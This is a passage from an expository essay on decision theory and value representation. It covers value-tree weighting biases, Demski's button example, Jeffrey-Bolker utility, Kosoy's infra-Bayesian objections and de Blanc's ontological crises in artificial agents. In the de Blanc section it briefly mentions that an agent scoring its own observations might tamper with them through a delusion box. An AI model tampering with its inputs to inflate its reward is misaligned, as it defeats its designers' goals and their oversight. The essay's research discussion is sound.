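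Instead, people gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several methods of measuring weights, but the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options than when they asked about each attribute. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes people notice it more and bring it to mind more easily.

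Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model people as starting from equal weights and adjusting them too little. Suppose a tenant's considered weight for location is 0.4, but the tenant moves only halfway there from equal weights. If location is one of three attributes, its weight starts at 0.33 and ends at about 0.37. If the researcher splits location into two attributes that deserve 0.2 each, there are four attributes, and each half of location moves from 0.25 to 0.225, for a total of 0.45.

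These averages may misrepresent individuals. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out that averaging across a large group tends to make the weights more equal. If every attribute gets roughly the same average weight, an attribute that the researcher splits in two will get about twice its previous weight relative to the others, even if no individual is biased in this way.

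The bias does exist in individuals, but not always in the same direction. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, says such changes occur because people choose numbers that reflect only how they rank the attributes, and researchers then scale the numbers so that the weights add up to one.

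An example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose two tenants give 10 points to the least important attribute, 20 to the next and 30 to the one after that. The first tenant cares somewhat less about location than about size, and the second cares slightly more. When location is a single attribute, it gets 10 of the first tenant's 30 points and 20 of the second's. If location is then split into the commute and the neighbourhood, and each matters less to both tenants than size does, both give size 30 points and the two parts of location 20 and 10. Location then gets half of the points. Its weight has risen from a third for the first tenant and fallen from two-thirds for the second, although neither has changed their mind about what matters.

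Some of the changes in weight may not be mistakes. A tenant who sees "location" split into "commute" and "noise at night" may realise they had forgotten about noise. The detailed tree then gives a better estimate of how much they care about location. Pöyhönen found signs that people show less bias once they understand the method better, although the groups in that experiment were small.

*Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an experiment that divided chances of winning money rather than features, so forgotten details can't explain its results. In it, 400 people chose between pairs of gambles shown in a table with a column for each possible event. Splitting one column into two, with the same prizes and the same total probability, made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble that did better in that event. A second split added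 6 to 7 points, but further splits added little. The effect was about 9 points smaller when part of the split event moved to the far right of the table.

Their model builds on the idea that people weigh how often they see a prize as well as its probability. Suppose gamble A pays 20 if a 40 per cent event happens, and gamble B pays 15 if the other, 60 per cent event happens. Someone values each gamble at halfway between its expected payoff and its average payoff per column. With one column for each event, A is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9, and B is worth (9 + 7.5)/2 = 8.25. If B's winning column is split into two of 30 per cent each, A is worth (8 + 6.67)/2, or about 7.3, and B is worth (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5. The person now prefers B, even though the chances and prizes are the same.

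This is the clearest evidence in this section that people's choices depend on how someone else has divided up a situation. The participants could see all the prizes and probabilities, so the split gave them no new information about the gambles. But like the wording effects in the previous section, the result doesn't show that they would defend their choices if they saw both tables side by side.

### Wholes that are more or less than their parts

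The philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of his examples was someone's awareness of a beautiful object. The object might have little value if nobody saw it, and awareness by itself might have little value too, but Moore thought the two together had great value.

A whole can also be worth less than the sum of its parts. In an example of Pollock's, you would like some vanilla ice cream, and a playful friend offers you a bowl if you eat a dill pickle first. Suppose the ice cream is worth 5 to you on its own, the pickle is worth 1, and eating the pickle followed by the ice cream is worth 2. The sum would be 6. Moore held that a part keeps its own value in every whole, so he would say that the ice cream is still worth 5 and the combination takes away 4. Pollock instead defines the value of a part P in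 a context C as

V(P | C) = V(P and C) − V(C),

which makes the ice cream worth 2 − 1 = 1 after the pickle. For deciding whether to accept the friend's offer, the two descriptions are equivalent.

Pollock thinks that agents add values by default and store a separate value for each combination they know to be an exception. He defends the default by pointing to how people reason about causes. People normally assume that a cause will still have its usual effect when other things are also happening, unless they have a reason to think otherwise. A pickle eaten with ice cream is such a reason, because it interferes with the way ice cream usually gives pleasure. Similarly, an urgent errand could make a visit to a friend too rushed to enjoy.

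A supporter of the representation view can point out that Pollock's "simple" parts are the ones with no smaller parts that the agent has stored values for. Pollock says explicitly that this is a fact about how the agent stores its values, not about the structure of the world. But if adding up the values of the parts gives the wrong value for a combination, the agent has to store a correction. Pollock also wants agents to judge a situation by how much they would like it if they had true beliefs about it. So for Pollock, the agent's representation determines which parts it adds up, but whether the total is right depends on how the agent would respond to the actual situation.

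The same feature can make one situation better and another worse. *Is Evaluation Holistic?* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, discusses whether people's desires for particular things are basic or derived from a ranking of whole worlds. Its example of sadistic pleasure shows why one might not be able to add up all the pleasure and pain in a world. Suppose a spectator's pleasure adds 5 to the value of a play, but the same amount of pleasure at watching someone being tortured makes things worse by 5. No single score for the pleasure works in both cases. The post's alternative is to assign utilities to whole worlds, which fits standard decision theory well but makes it less clear how strong any particular desire is.

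Comparing values without adding them doesn't remove the difficulty. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) counts one situation as at least as good as another if it satisfies every value the other does. He describes a host, Mary, who values inviting her friend Ann and values inviting her friend Bob. But Ann and Bob have just split up, and Mary doesn't value inviting both together. If these are her only values, the rule still ranks a party with both friends above a party with just one, because it satisfies both values. If Mary also values avoiding embarrassing scenes, neither party ranks above the other, because each satisfies a value that the other doesn't.

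Schwarz suggests another response, which is to treat a failure of separability as a sign that the list of features is incomplete. Someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but doesn't want to drink every day cannot score each day's wine separately, so their list also needs to include whether they had wine the day before. In the torture example, we could replace "pleasure" with "pleasure at a play" and "pleasure at someone's suffering". This favours the situation view, because what someone takes pleasure in is a fact about the situation, and the new features describe the situation more accurately.

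But adding features can make any preferences look additive. In the extreme case, the list has one feature, "everything about the world", whose subvalue is the utility of the world. The new features may also be impossible to vary independently. For example, changing whether you had wine on Tuesday also changes Wednesday's entry for whether you had wine the day before. Debreu's theorem assumes that the agent can rank every combination of features, so it doesn't directly apply to such a list. Schwarz's suggestion is most convincing when we have independent reason to think the person cares about the added feature, as we surely do with torture.

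### Preferences about fragments

An agent may have firm preferences about some parts of a situation without having an opinion about the whole. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a model of such partial preferences, although he later replaced it with another version. He divides the variables that describe a world into a foreground, which the agent is thinking about, and a background, which contains everything else. The agent has a partial preference for one foreground, y, over another, y′, if

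U(y, z) > U(y′, z)

for every background z that the agent treats as normal. For example, a keeper might prefer a pond with fish to one without, whatever the weather, the price of feed or the result of the next election. A single comparison between small fragments therefore covers an enormous number of worlds, and the keeper doesn't have to imagine any of them in full.

Partial preferences are closely related to separability. Suppose that an agent has a complete ranking of worlds, and that for every group of features it ranks the possible foregrounds in the same order whatever the background. The agent's preferences are then strongly separable, and if at least three features matter, Debreu's theorem provides an additive utility function. Real people have far fewer partial preferences than this, and some of the ones they have conflict. Imagine a tenant who has three partial preferences at different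 times:

- A central flat is better than a suburban one, whatever its size and rent.
- A small flat is better than a large one, because there is less to clean, whatever its location and rent.
- A large suburban flat is better than a small central one, because it feels like a proper home, whatever the rent.

Suppose three flats have the same rent. The tenant prefers the small central flat to the small suburban one, the small suburban flat to the large suburban one, and the large suburban flat to the small central one. No utility function can fit these preferences, because the small central flat would need a higher number than itself. Building a utility function requires dropping one of the preferences or limiting the backgrounds it applies to. If the number of worlds is finite, removing every such circle is enough for a utility function to exist.

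Removing the circles usually leaves many possible utility functions. If the tenant gives up the third preference, the other two rank the small central flat highest and the large suburban one lowest, but they don't settle whether a large central flat is better than a small suburban one. They also don't show how much the tenant prefers one flat to another, which the tenant would need to know to choose between gambles. A full utility function therefore requires information about how strong the preferences are and a way to compare their strengths.

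It also requires a clear idea of which backgrounds are normal, and here the agent's representation matters most. The keeper who prefers a pond with fish "whatever else is true" has probably never considered that the fish might carry a disease that kills the neighbours' ducks. A utility function based on the keeper's literal words would rank a pond of diseased fish above an empty one, which is surely not what the keeper meant.

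## The button that may never be pressed: what a utility function is a function of

The utility function took complete worlds as input for the pond and lists of features for the flats. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that a rational agent can do without a utility function on complete worlds. His main example is a game with one button, where pressing it on any day is worth 10 to the player and never pressing it is worth −10. Waiting one more day therefore makes the player no worse off, but waiting every day leaves them 20 worse off than pressing.

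### Reading an endless history

We can write a complete history of the game as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. The string 0001000… describes a player who presses on day 4. The utility of a history is 10 if the string contains a 1 and −10 if it doesn't. No program can compute this function from the string.

To compute a utility in this sense, a program takes the string and a margin of error, reads as many digits as it needs, then stops and prints a number within that margin of the right answer. Suppose a program could do this with a margin of 1. Given a string of all zeros, it would have to stop eventually, say after 1,000 digits, and print a number between −11 and −9. If it is then given the history in which the player presses on day 1,001, the first 1,000 digits are the same, so it stops at the same place and prints the same number,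 which is wrong because this history has a utility of 10. If the program reads more digits before stopping, we can choose a later day.

A computable utility function therefore can't depend much on the distant future. If pressing on day t were worth 10/2^t and never pressing were worth 0, a program could get within 0.01 of the true utility by reading nine digits. If all nine are zeros, the utility is at most 10/2^10, or about 0.0098, so the program can print 0.

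Whether a program can compute the utility of a history also depends partly on how we write the history down. Suppose we add a digit at the front, which is 1 if the player ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. A program could then find the utility by reading that digit. But nobody watching the game could know the digit until the player pressed, and the new notation allows strings that describe no possible history, such as a 1 followed by endless zeros.

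### Reductive utility

Demski uses the button against a position that he calls reductive utility. It combines three claims:

- Possible worlds are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which of them is actual.
- A utility function from worlds to numbers represents a rational agent's preferences.
- This utility function is computable.

On this position, everything there is to know about a world follows from statements about its basic ingredients, such as the positions of particles. If an agent values beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to find them among the particles. Once all the physical facts are settled, there is also nothing left to be uncertain about, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. (Demski allows for exceptions, such as an agent's beliefs about where in the universe it is.)

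The main reason for the third claim is that an agent has to use its utility function. If the function is in the brain, some mechanism there must be able to evaluate it. A defender of reductive utility could even welcome the result about the button, because it rules out a preference that leads to paradox. Demski thinks the preference may be legitimate. For example, someone might want their language never to die out. No finite stretch of history could satisfy that preference, but it doesn't seem confused.

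It isn't clear that many people hold all three claims. Demski doesn't recall seeing anyone defend them in print, and he acknowledges that he may be attacking a straw man. In a later comment, he says he set up "a false dichotomy" to make several points at once and made the position more extreme than necessary. Someone could drop computability and keep the other two claims.

The situation view doesn't require any of the three. A keeper can value there being fish in the pond without having a function that finds fish among particles or assigning a number to every possible universe. The button is a problem for the situation view only if valuing a situation requires computing its value from a complete description.

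### Lotteries, acts and propositions

The standard theorems about utility don't require complete physical worlds either. Each shows that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its ranking of certain items meets certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes three of these theorems, which differ in what the agent ranks.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What the utility function takes | Source of the probabilities |
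|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) | Lotteries over outcomes | Outcomes | Stated in the lotteries |
| Savage (1954) | Acts, which assign an outcome to each state | Outcomes | The agent's preferences |
| Jeffrey and Bolker (1965–1967) | Propositions | Propositions | The agent's preferences, but not uniquely |

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent's choices between lotteries show how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok has utility 3/4. An outcome can be anything that matters to the agent. For the button, we could use two outcomes, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", and the utility function would be a list of two numbers.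 The player would then not have to compute the utility, but would still need a probability for each outcome.

Savage's agent ranks every function from states to outcomes, including some that make no sense. Someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather needs an outcome such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The theorem requires them to rank an act that produces this outcome in cold weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post comparing Savage's approach with Jeffrey's, gives the more extreme example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

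The post also objects that Savage's agent has no probabilities for its own acts, since states cover only what the agent can't control. This matters for the button, where the only uncertainty is what the player will do. Savage's player can rank plans, such as pressing on day 4, but can't be 90 per cent sure of pressing eventually. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that we could stretch the definitions of "state" and "act" to cover such beliefs. That may work, but it gives up the clear separation between what the agent controls and what it is uncertain about.

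Richard Jeffrey's theory has no such separation. Its agent assigns both a probability and a value to propositions, including "I will press the button today". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem. One of its conditions, called averaging, is that if propositions A and B can't both be true, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both. For example, if you prefer one museum to another, visiting one or the other should rank between the two. Another condition, impartiality, is less obvious. It requires the agent to be consistent in a certain way about which propositions it treats as equally probable, and Jeffrey admitted that it is "there because we need it".

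Bolker's theorem also requires the agent to rank every pair of propositions that it considers possible. The tenant and the keeper had firm preferences about only a few fragments, so neither comes close to meeting this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that it be possible to complete the agent's preferences without breaking the other rules.

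### The falling value of the game

Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A and V(A) for its value. If A and B can't both be true, Jeffrey's rule is

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "A or B" is thus the average of the two values, weighted by how probable A and B are.

Demski's player starts with an even chance of never pressing the button. Suppose instead that the probability of never pressing is 0.1, and the probability of pressing on day t is 0.9 × 2^(−t). This gives 0.45 for day 1, 0.225 for day 2, and so on, adding up to 0.9. At the start, the value of the game is

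0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

If three days pass without a press, the player can rule out the first three days, which had a total probability of 0.7875. That leaves 0.1125 for all the later days and 0.1 for never. The value of the game is now

[0.1125 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10)] / [0.1125 + 0.1] = 0.125 / 0.2125,

or about 0.6.

| Days without a press | Chance of pressing later | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
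| 0 | 0.90 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −9.8 |

Each of these values takes only a little arithmetic, even though no program can compute the utility of a complete history. The player only has to revise a probability each day and doesn't have to know whether it will ever press. The value approaches −10 but never reaches it, so a player who never presses never observes the loss.

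This player would press immediately, as Demski says, because pressing today is certainly worth 10 and waiting is worth less than 10 if there is any chance of never pressing. But a player who knows that about itself should be certain of pressing on day 1, not 45 per cent sure. Philosophers disagree about whether agents can have probabilities for the options they are choosing between. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Notes to Decision Theory*, mention Joyce and Rabinowicz as two who think that such probabilities make sense and that deliberation often needs them.

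The value of the game doesn't depend on how we divide it. If we separate pressing on day 1 from pressing later, we get 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, as before. The keeper who scored ponds by the square roots of their parts got a higher total from a finer division. Jeffrey's rule avoids this because splitting a proposition also divides its probability among the parts.

### Two players with the same preferences

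Savage's theorem determines the agent's probabilities uniquely, and its utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. Bolker's theorem usually doesn't. Here are two players who rank every proposition about the game in the same order:

| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of never pressing | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Value of never pressing | −10 | −100 |
| Value of pressing | 10 | 9.09 |
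| Probability of pressing on day 4 | 0.056 | 0.062 |
| Value of the game at the start | 8 | 8 |

We get the second player's numbers by multiplying each proposition's probability by 0.05V + 0.6, where V is the proposition's value for the first player, and dividing V by the same factor. The new numbers also obey Jeffrey's rule. The order of preference stays the same because V/(0.05V + 0.6) increases with V from −10 to 10.

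The players even disagree about which propositions are more probable. The first thinks never pressing is more likely than pressing on day 4, and the second thinks the opposite. Their preferences among propositions can't show whether they consider never pressing bad and fairly likely or terrible and very unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this ambiguity may be one reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce doesn't see it as a fault, because he thinks it unreasonable to expect preferences alone to reveal a person's beliefs. The ambiguity disappears if we also know which propositions the agent considers more probable and those judgments meet certain conditions.

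### Between worlds and sentences

Jeffrey's theory seems at first to favour the representation view, because its agent values things it can think about. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers all of them from experience. Demski stresses that there need not be any worlds. A world would be a proposition so specific that nothing could be added to it, and Bolker's theorem assumes no such propositions exist. However detailed a proposition is, we can always add how some coin would land if tossed.

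Jeffrey's theory assigns values to propositions, not sentences. It treats logically equivalent sentences as expressing the same proposition, so it can give them only one value. If the keeper knows that there were 100 carp, "40 are alive" and "60 are dead" get the same value. Values are therefore representation-invariant by definition, unlike in theories that start from sentences, such as Blume and colleagues'. Jeffrey's theory can't describe, let alone defend, a person who values the pond differently under the two descriptions.

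If we identify a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true, as we did with partial situations, we can define V(A) as the average utility of those worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey's rule follows because the average over "A or B" is the weighted average of the averages over A and over B. Anyone who maximises expected utility over worlds therefore obeys the rule.

We can also get from propositions back to worlds, at least in theory. The mathematician Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that any system of propositions with the usual "and", "or" and "not" can be represented by sets of points. Each point consistently settles every proposition as true or false, so it is much like a possible world. A supporter of the situation view could say that Jeffrey's theory still implies worlds even though it doesn't mention them. But the agent never has to consider these points one at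 a time, and the button example shows that a utility function on them may be impossible to compute.

The two views also interpret the numbers differently. On the situation view, the player's initial value of 8 was an estimate of a utility that would turn out to be either 10 or −10. Jeffrey's theory has no separate utility that the 8 could be an estimate of. Before the game began, the player also gave "no press in the first three days" a value of about 0.6. When those three days have passed without a press, the player has learned that this less valuable proposition is true, but has not corrected the 8. A supporter of the representation view can therefore use the whole theory without mentioning an outside standard.

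The player wants the button pressed at some point, and no observation could ever rule that out. So it can't be valuing an observation or a belief that it will one day have. Its preference is about how things are, like Wentworth's wish to have his name on a spacecraft. The example therefore supports the situation view about what the player values, but undermines the idea that the player must score complete worlds to have this preference.

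### A button pressed by a random program

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy doubts that Demski's arithmetic would work in many other cases. The averages the agent needs may all be computable even when the utility of a history is not, but she asks how often this happens.

In her counterexample, somebody writes a computer program before the game begins by flipping a coin for each digit. A machine then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. Histories like this are easy to generate, because the machine only has to run the program a little further each day. But no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because it equals the probability that a random program eventually stops, known as Chaitin's constant.

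To see why, suppose we knew the constant to k binary digits. We could run all possible programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped, until the total matched the digits we knew. The programs that would stop later would then have a total probability of less than 2^(−k). A program k digits long has a probability of 2^(−k), so if it was still running, it would never stop. If we could do this for every k, we could find out whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

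If c is the constant, the game is worth 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10, so the player can't compute the value either. But it can find a lower limit. For example, if programs with a total probability of 0.5 have already stopped, the game is worth at least 0. Running the programs for longer may raise the limit, but the player has no general way of knowing how much further it will rise.

Kosoy's example shows that valuing propositions instead of worlds doesn't by itself make an agent's values computable. It doesn't affect the original example, where the probabilities were simple. Demski had already warned that complicated probabilities could make the calculation extremely difficult. Kosoy also questions whether a theory of rational agents needs uncomputable utilities. She would rather understand the simplest interesting case first, and she thinks computable utilities are still far from fully understood.

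### Procrastinating without inconsistency

Demski draws on Jeffrey's theory, but the position he favours is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens. An agent facing Kosoy's random program could start with a guess about the constant and improve it as more programs stopped. On this approach, utility is an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating, and there need not be a function that takes a world and returns its utility.

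In the original game, this agent presses the button as soon as it has any doubt that it will do so later. But suppose there is a reward for waiting. Let pressing on day t be worth 10 − 1/t, which is 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.9 on day 10, while never pressing is still worth −10. No day is the best one to press. If the player expects to press at some distant date, when it will be worth almost 10, but thinks there is a probability d that it never will, waiting is worth about

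(1 − d) × 10 + d × (−10) = 10 − 20d.

This is more than 10 − 1/t when d is below 1/(20t). The player can therefore justify waiting on day 1 if its doubt is below 5 per cent, on day 10 if it is below 0.5 per cent, and on day 100 if it is below 0.05 per cent. With a steady doubt of 1 per cent, it would press by day 6. If its doubt shrinks fast enough to stay below 1/(20t), it waits forever.

Logical induction doesn't prevent this. As Demski explains, it doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs will approach the truth about questions like whether a program ever stops or whether a procrastinator ever acts. He calls it "perfectly coherent" for an agent to believe that it will stop procrastinating even though it won't.

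On the representation view, it is hard to say what this player does wrong. Its choices fit its expectations, nobody can easily exploit those expectations, and no single day proves that it will never press. Yet it gets the worst result in the game. Demski notes that people who had built such a system might strongly object. They would be comparing what the player expects with what it does over the whole of history, which is the kind of standard the situation view provides. A supporter of the representation view could reply that the builders are only applying their own expectations. But the builders would presumably want to know if they were wrong about the player, so their expectations are also about what the player actually does.

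Kosoy remains unconvinced that logical induction solves the problem. She thinks Demski believes that it could but hasn't shown it.

### What the propositions are made of

Kosoy's other objections are about the domain. She agrees with Demski that physical worlds are an awkward choice, because an agent would have to change the domain of its utility function whenever its theory of physics improved. But she finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory, and she is frustrated that the post doesn't define the framework precisely. A complete solution would also need to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it updates their values after an observation. Someone would then have to prove that such an agent behaves well.

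*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* partly answers the question about language. It requires an agent's propositions to include everything the agent can meaningfully consider, including its own acts, and to exclude whatever the agent is certain can't happen. This restricts the domain but doesn't explain how the agent comes to have one set of propositions and not another. The post presents the framework as a useful starting point that doesn't solve every problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

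A natural answer to the question about updating is that, after learning E, the agent can give each proposition A the value it previously gave to "A and E". Doing this each day produces the falling values in the game. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests taking Jeffrey's rule as a basic axiom alongside the usual laws of probability, which makes it possible to define the value of one proposition given another without Bolker's theorem. But updating this way works only if E is already among the agent's propositions. It doesn't cover a player who acquires a new concept or works out by thought alone that a certain program never stops, so Kosoy's objection still applies in these cases.

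She also argues that the problem of the domain can be solved without giving up utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops a theory in which an agent considers hypotheses about both physical states and computations. Different hypotheses can describe the physical world in entirely different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out under each hypothesis. A utility function can then refer to computations, so it doesn't have to change when the agent switches from a theory of particles to a theory of strings.

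The theory replaces ordinary expected utility with a more cautious rule. In simplified form, the agent considers a range of probabilities and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. If the chance that the button is ever pressed could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the game's expected utility could be anything from 2 to 8, and the agent values the game at 2.

Kosoy concedes that this solution has a drawback, which she calls the monotonicity principle. Roughly, the agent can never consider a world worse just because the universe runs an additional computation. If someone's suffering is a computation, such an agent would have no reason to prevent it for its own sake. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically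 strange.

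## A learner that redraws its categories: what happens to its values

A keeper who learns might only revise the probability that the pond has fish, which leaves its utility function unchanged. Or it might discover that some of the things it has been counting as fish are plastic decoys. Its model had only two states, "fish" and "no fish", and neither fits a pond of decoys. Adding decoys to the model is an ontology change, a revision of the kinds of things the model contains. This changes the state space, the set of possibilities the model distinguishes, and the old utility function assigns no numbers to the new possibilities.

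On the situation view, the keeper wanted something from the pond all along, and a better model helps it estimate how much of that the pond contains. On the representation view, it valued "fish" as its old model represented them, and the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The keeper has to work out new values from the old ones, unless its utility function refers to something that every model shares, as in infra-Bayesian physicalism.

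### From four places to five

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the machine's designers can state the goal in terms of atoms. If the machine then learns quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it is no longer obvious how to apply the goal.

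An agent that scores only its observations would avoid the problem, because its possible observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and because the agent might tamper with its observations, as agents with a delusion box do. He instead tries to translate the utility function into the new model.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and that state fixes the probability of each observation. The translation, φ, matches each state s of the new model to the states of the old one, with weights that add up to 1. The new state's utility is the weighted average of the old utilities:

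U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U₀(t),

where the sum runs over all the old states t.

To find the weights, de Blanc looks for the closest match between the structures of the two models, ignoring the states' names. This requires a second translation, ψ, from the old model to the new one. If φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and ψ translates that prediction back, the result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the φ and ψ with the smallest total.

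In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for φ and ψ by making small improvements from random starting points, and it got stuck at several different answers. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

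| New place, from the left | Matching old place | Inherited utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see the right end in either model. Suppose instead that it had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, two steps from the left end and one from the right. In the longer corridor, the third place is still two steps from the left end, but the fourth is now one step from the right. The translation gives the fourth place a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. But an agent that liked its old spot for its distance from a door on the left should go to the third. Nothing in the old utility function determines which of the two places is correct.

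The translation also loses information. Going from four places to five and back returns each place to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. On the opposite round trip, the middle of the five places returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28, although de Blanc describes that trip as nearly faithful too.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests that a programmer could write the utility function for one model and, before turning the agent on, have it translated to every model the agent might come to hold. The agent would then always have a utility function, though some of the translations might be poor.

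The method compares two models without referring to the actual corridor, so someone who holds the representation view could use it as a rule for moving from one representation to the next. But de Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both are models of the same reality, and this reason fits more naturally with the view that the agent's goal was about the corridor.

### What is wrong with 6 points for a decoy?

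Suppose the old state "fish" was worth 10 to the keeper and "no fish" was worth 0. The new model has three states, one of which is "decoy". Decoys look like fish on the screen but never eat, so a matching procedure gives them a weight of 0.6 for "fish" and 0.4 for "no fish".

| New state | Weight on old "fish" | Inherited utility |
|---|---|---|
| Live fish | 1 | 10 |
| Decoys | 0.6 | 6 |
| Empty water | 0 | 0 |

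If the keeper can buy either decoys or young carp with a 50 per cent chance of survival, it buys the decoys, because they are worth 6 and the carp 5. It is hard to say by what standard this would be a mistake. The old utility function doesn't provide one, because it gave 10 to "fish", and the keeper's model was in that state whether the shapes on the screen showed live fish or plastic decoys. On the representation view, the keeper could go wrong only by making an error in the translation or ending up with values that conflict.

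The situation view works only if there is a fact about what the keeper wanted before it knew about decoys. The best evidence is how the keeper would have answered if someone had asked whether plastic fish would do. If it wanted carp to sell, it would have said no, so decoys should get 0. If it wanted something pretty to look at, it might have said yes, so they should get about 10. The 6 is wrong in both cases, because the 0.6 weight measures how closely decoys resemble fish in the model's predictions, not how well they serve the keeper's purpose.

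This standard works because the keeper could have understood the question. The machine that knew only classical physics could not have understood a question about quantum states, and the agent in the corridor could have understood one about a fifth place but might have had no answer. In such cases, defenders of the situation view have to allow that the old value was indeterminate. The agent then has to decide on a value, and there may be none for it to discover.

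The keeper could also arrive at 6 in a more sensible way. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that it wanted anything fish-like and 40 per cent sure that it wanted live fish. Decoys then have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This keeper treats the 6 as an estimate and has a reason to think further before buying. If it concludes that decoys count, it buys them and gets 10. If it concludes that they don't, it buys the carp and gets 5. Thinking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which is 2 more than buying the decoys immediately. A keeper that got its 6 from the matching procedure has no such reason to think further.

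### Splitting an option and asking again

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a general result about the benefit of thinking further. Their agent follows Jeffrey's theory but has considered only some of the propositions it could consider. It can split an option, such as stocking a pond, into finer ones, such as stocking it with carp or with pike. Their main condition is that the option's present value must equal the value the agent expects it to have after the split. If stocking the pond is worth 6, for example, the agent might expect one kind of fish to be worth 9 and the other 3, without knowing which. It gets 6 on average if it doesn't think about the difference, but if it does, it can choose the kind worth 9.

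According to the theorem, which leaves out the effort of thinking, splitting the best available option has a positive expected value if the agent is uncertain about the result. London and Mohseni give the example of an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange and assume that whatever one gains the other loses, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

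De Blanc's translation doesn't satisfy London and Mohseni's condition, which allows a particular discovery to lower an option's value but requires that the agent not expect this in advance. The translation gives every new state an average of old utilities, so no new state can be worth more than the best old one. Suppose one in ten of the things the keeper called "fish" were decoys. With live fish at 10 and decoys at 6, the average value of what the keeper called "fish" falls from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A keeper who planned to use de Blanc's method would know that splitting "fish" could lower its value but never raise it. To keep the average at 10 while giving decoys 0, the keeper would have to value live fish at about 11.1.

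But their theory covers only cases where the new possibilities divide up the old ones, as carp and pike divide up "stock the pond". It doesn't cover de Blanc's example, where the middle of the five new places isn't part of any one of the original four. London and Mohseni let the agent have an option for everything it hasn't thought of and discover new actions by splitting that option, but this assumes that the agent has already put a value on what it hasn't thought of.

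### When utility is part of the model

An agent could also be uncertain about what its utility depends on. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that revise their causal models. Utility is a variable in these models, so an agent can have false beliefs about the equation that determines it, as it can about the rest of the model.

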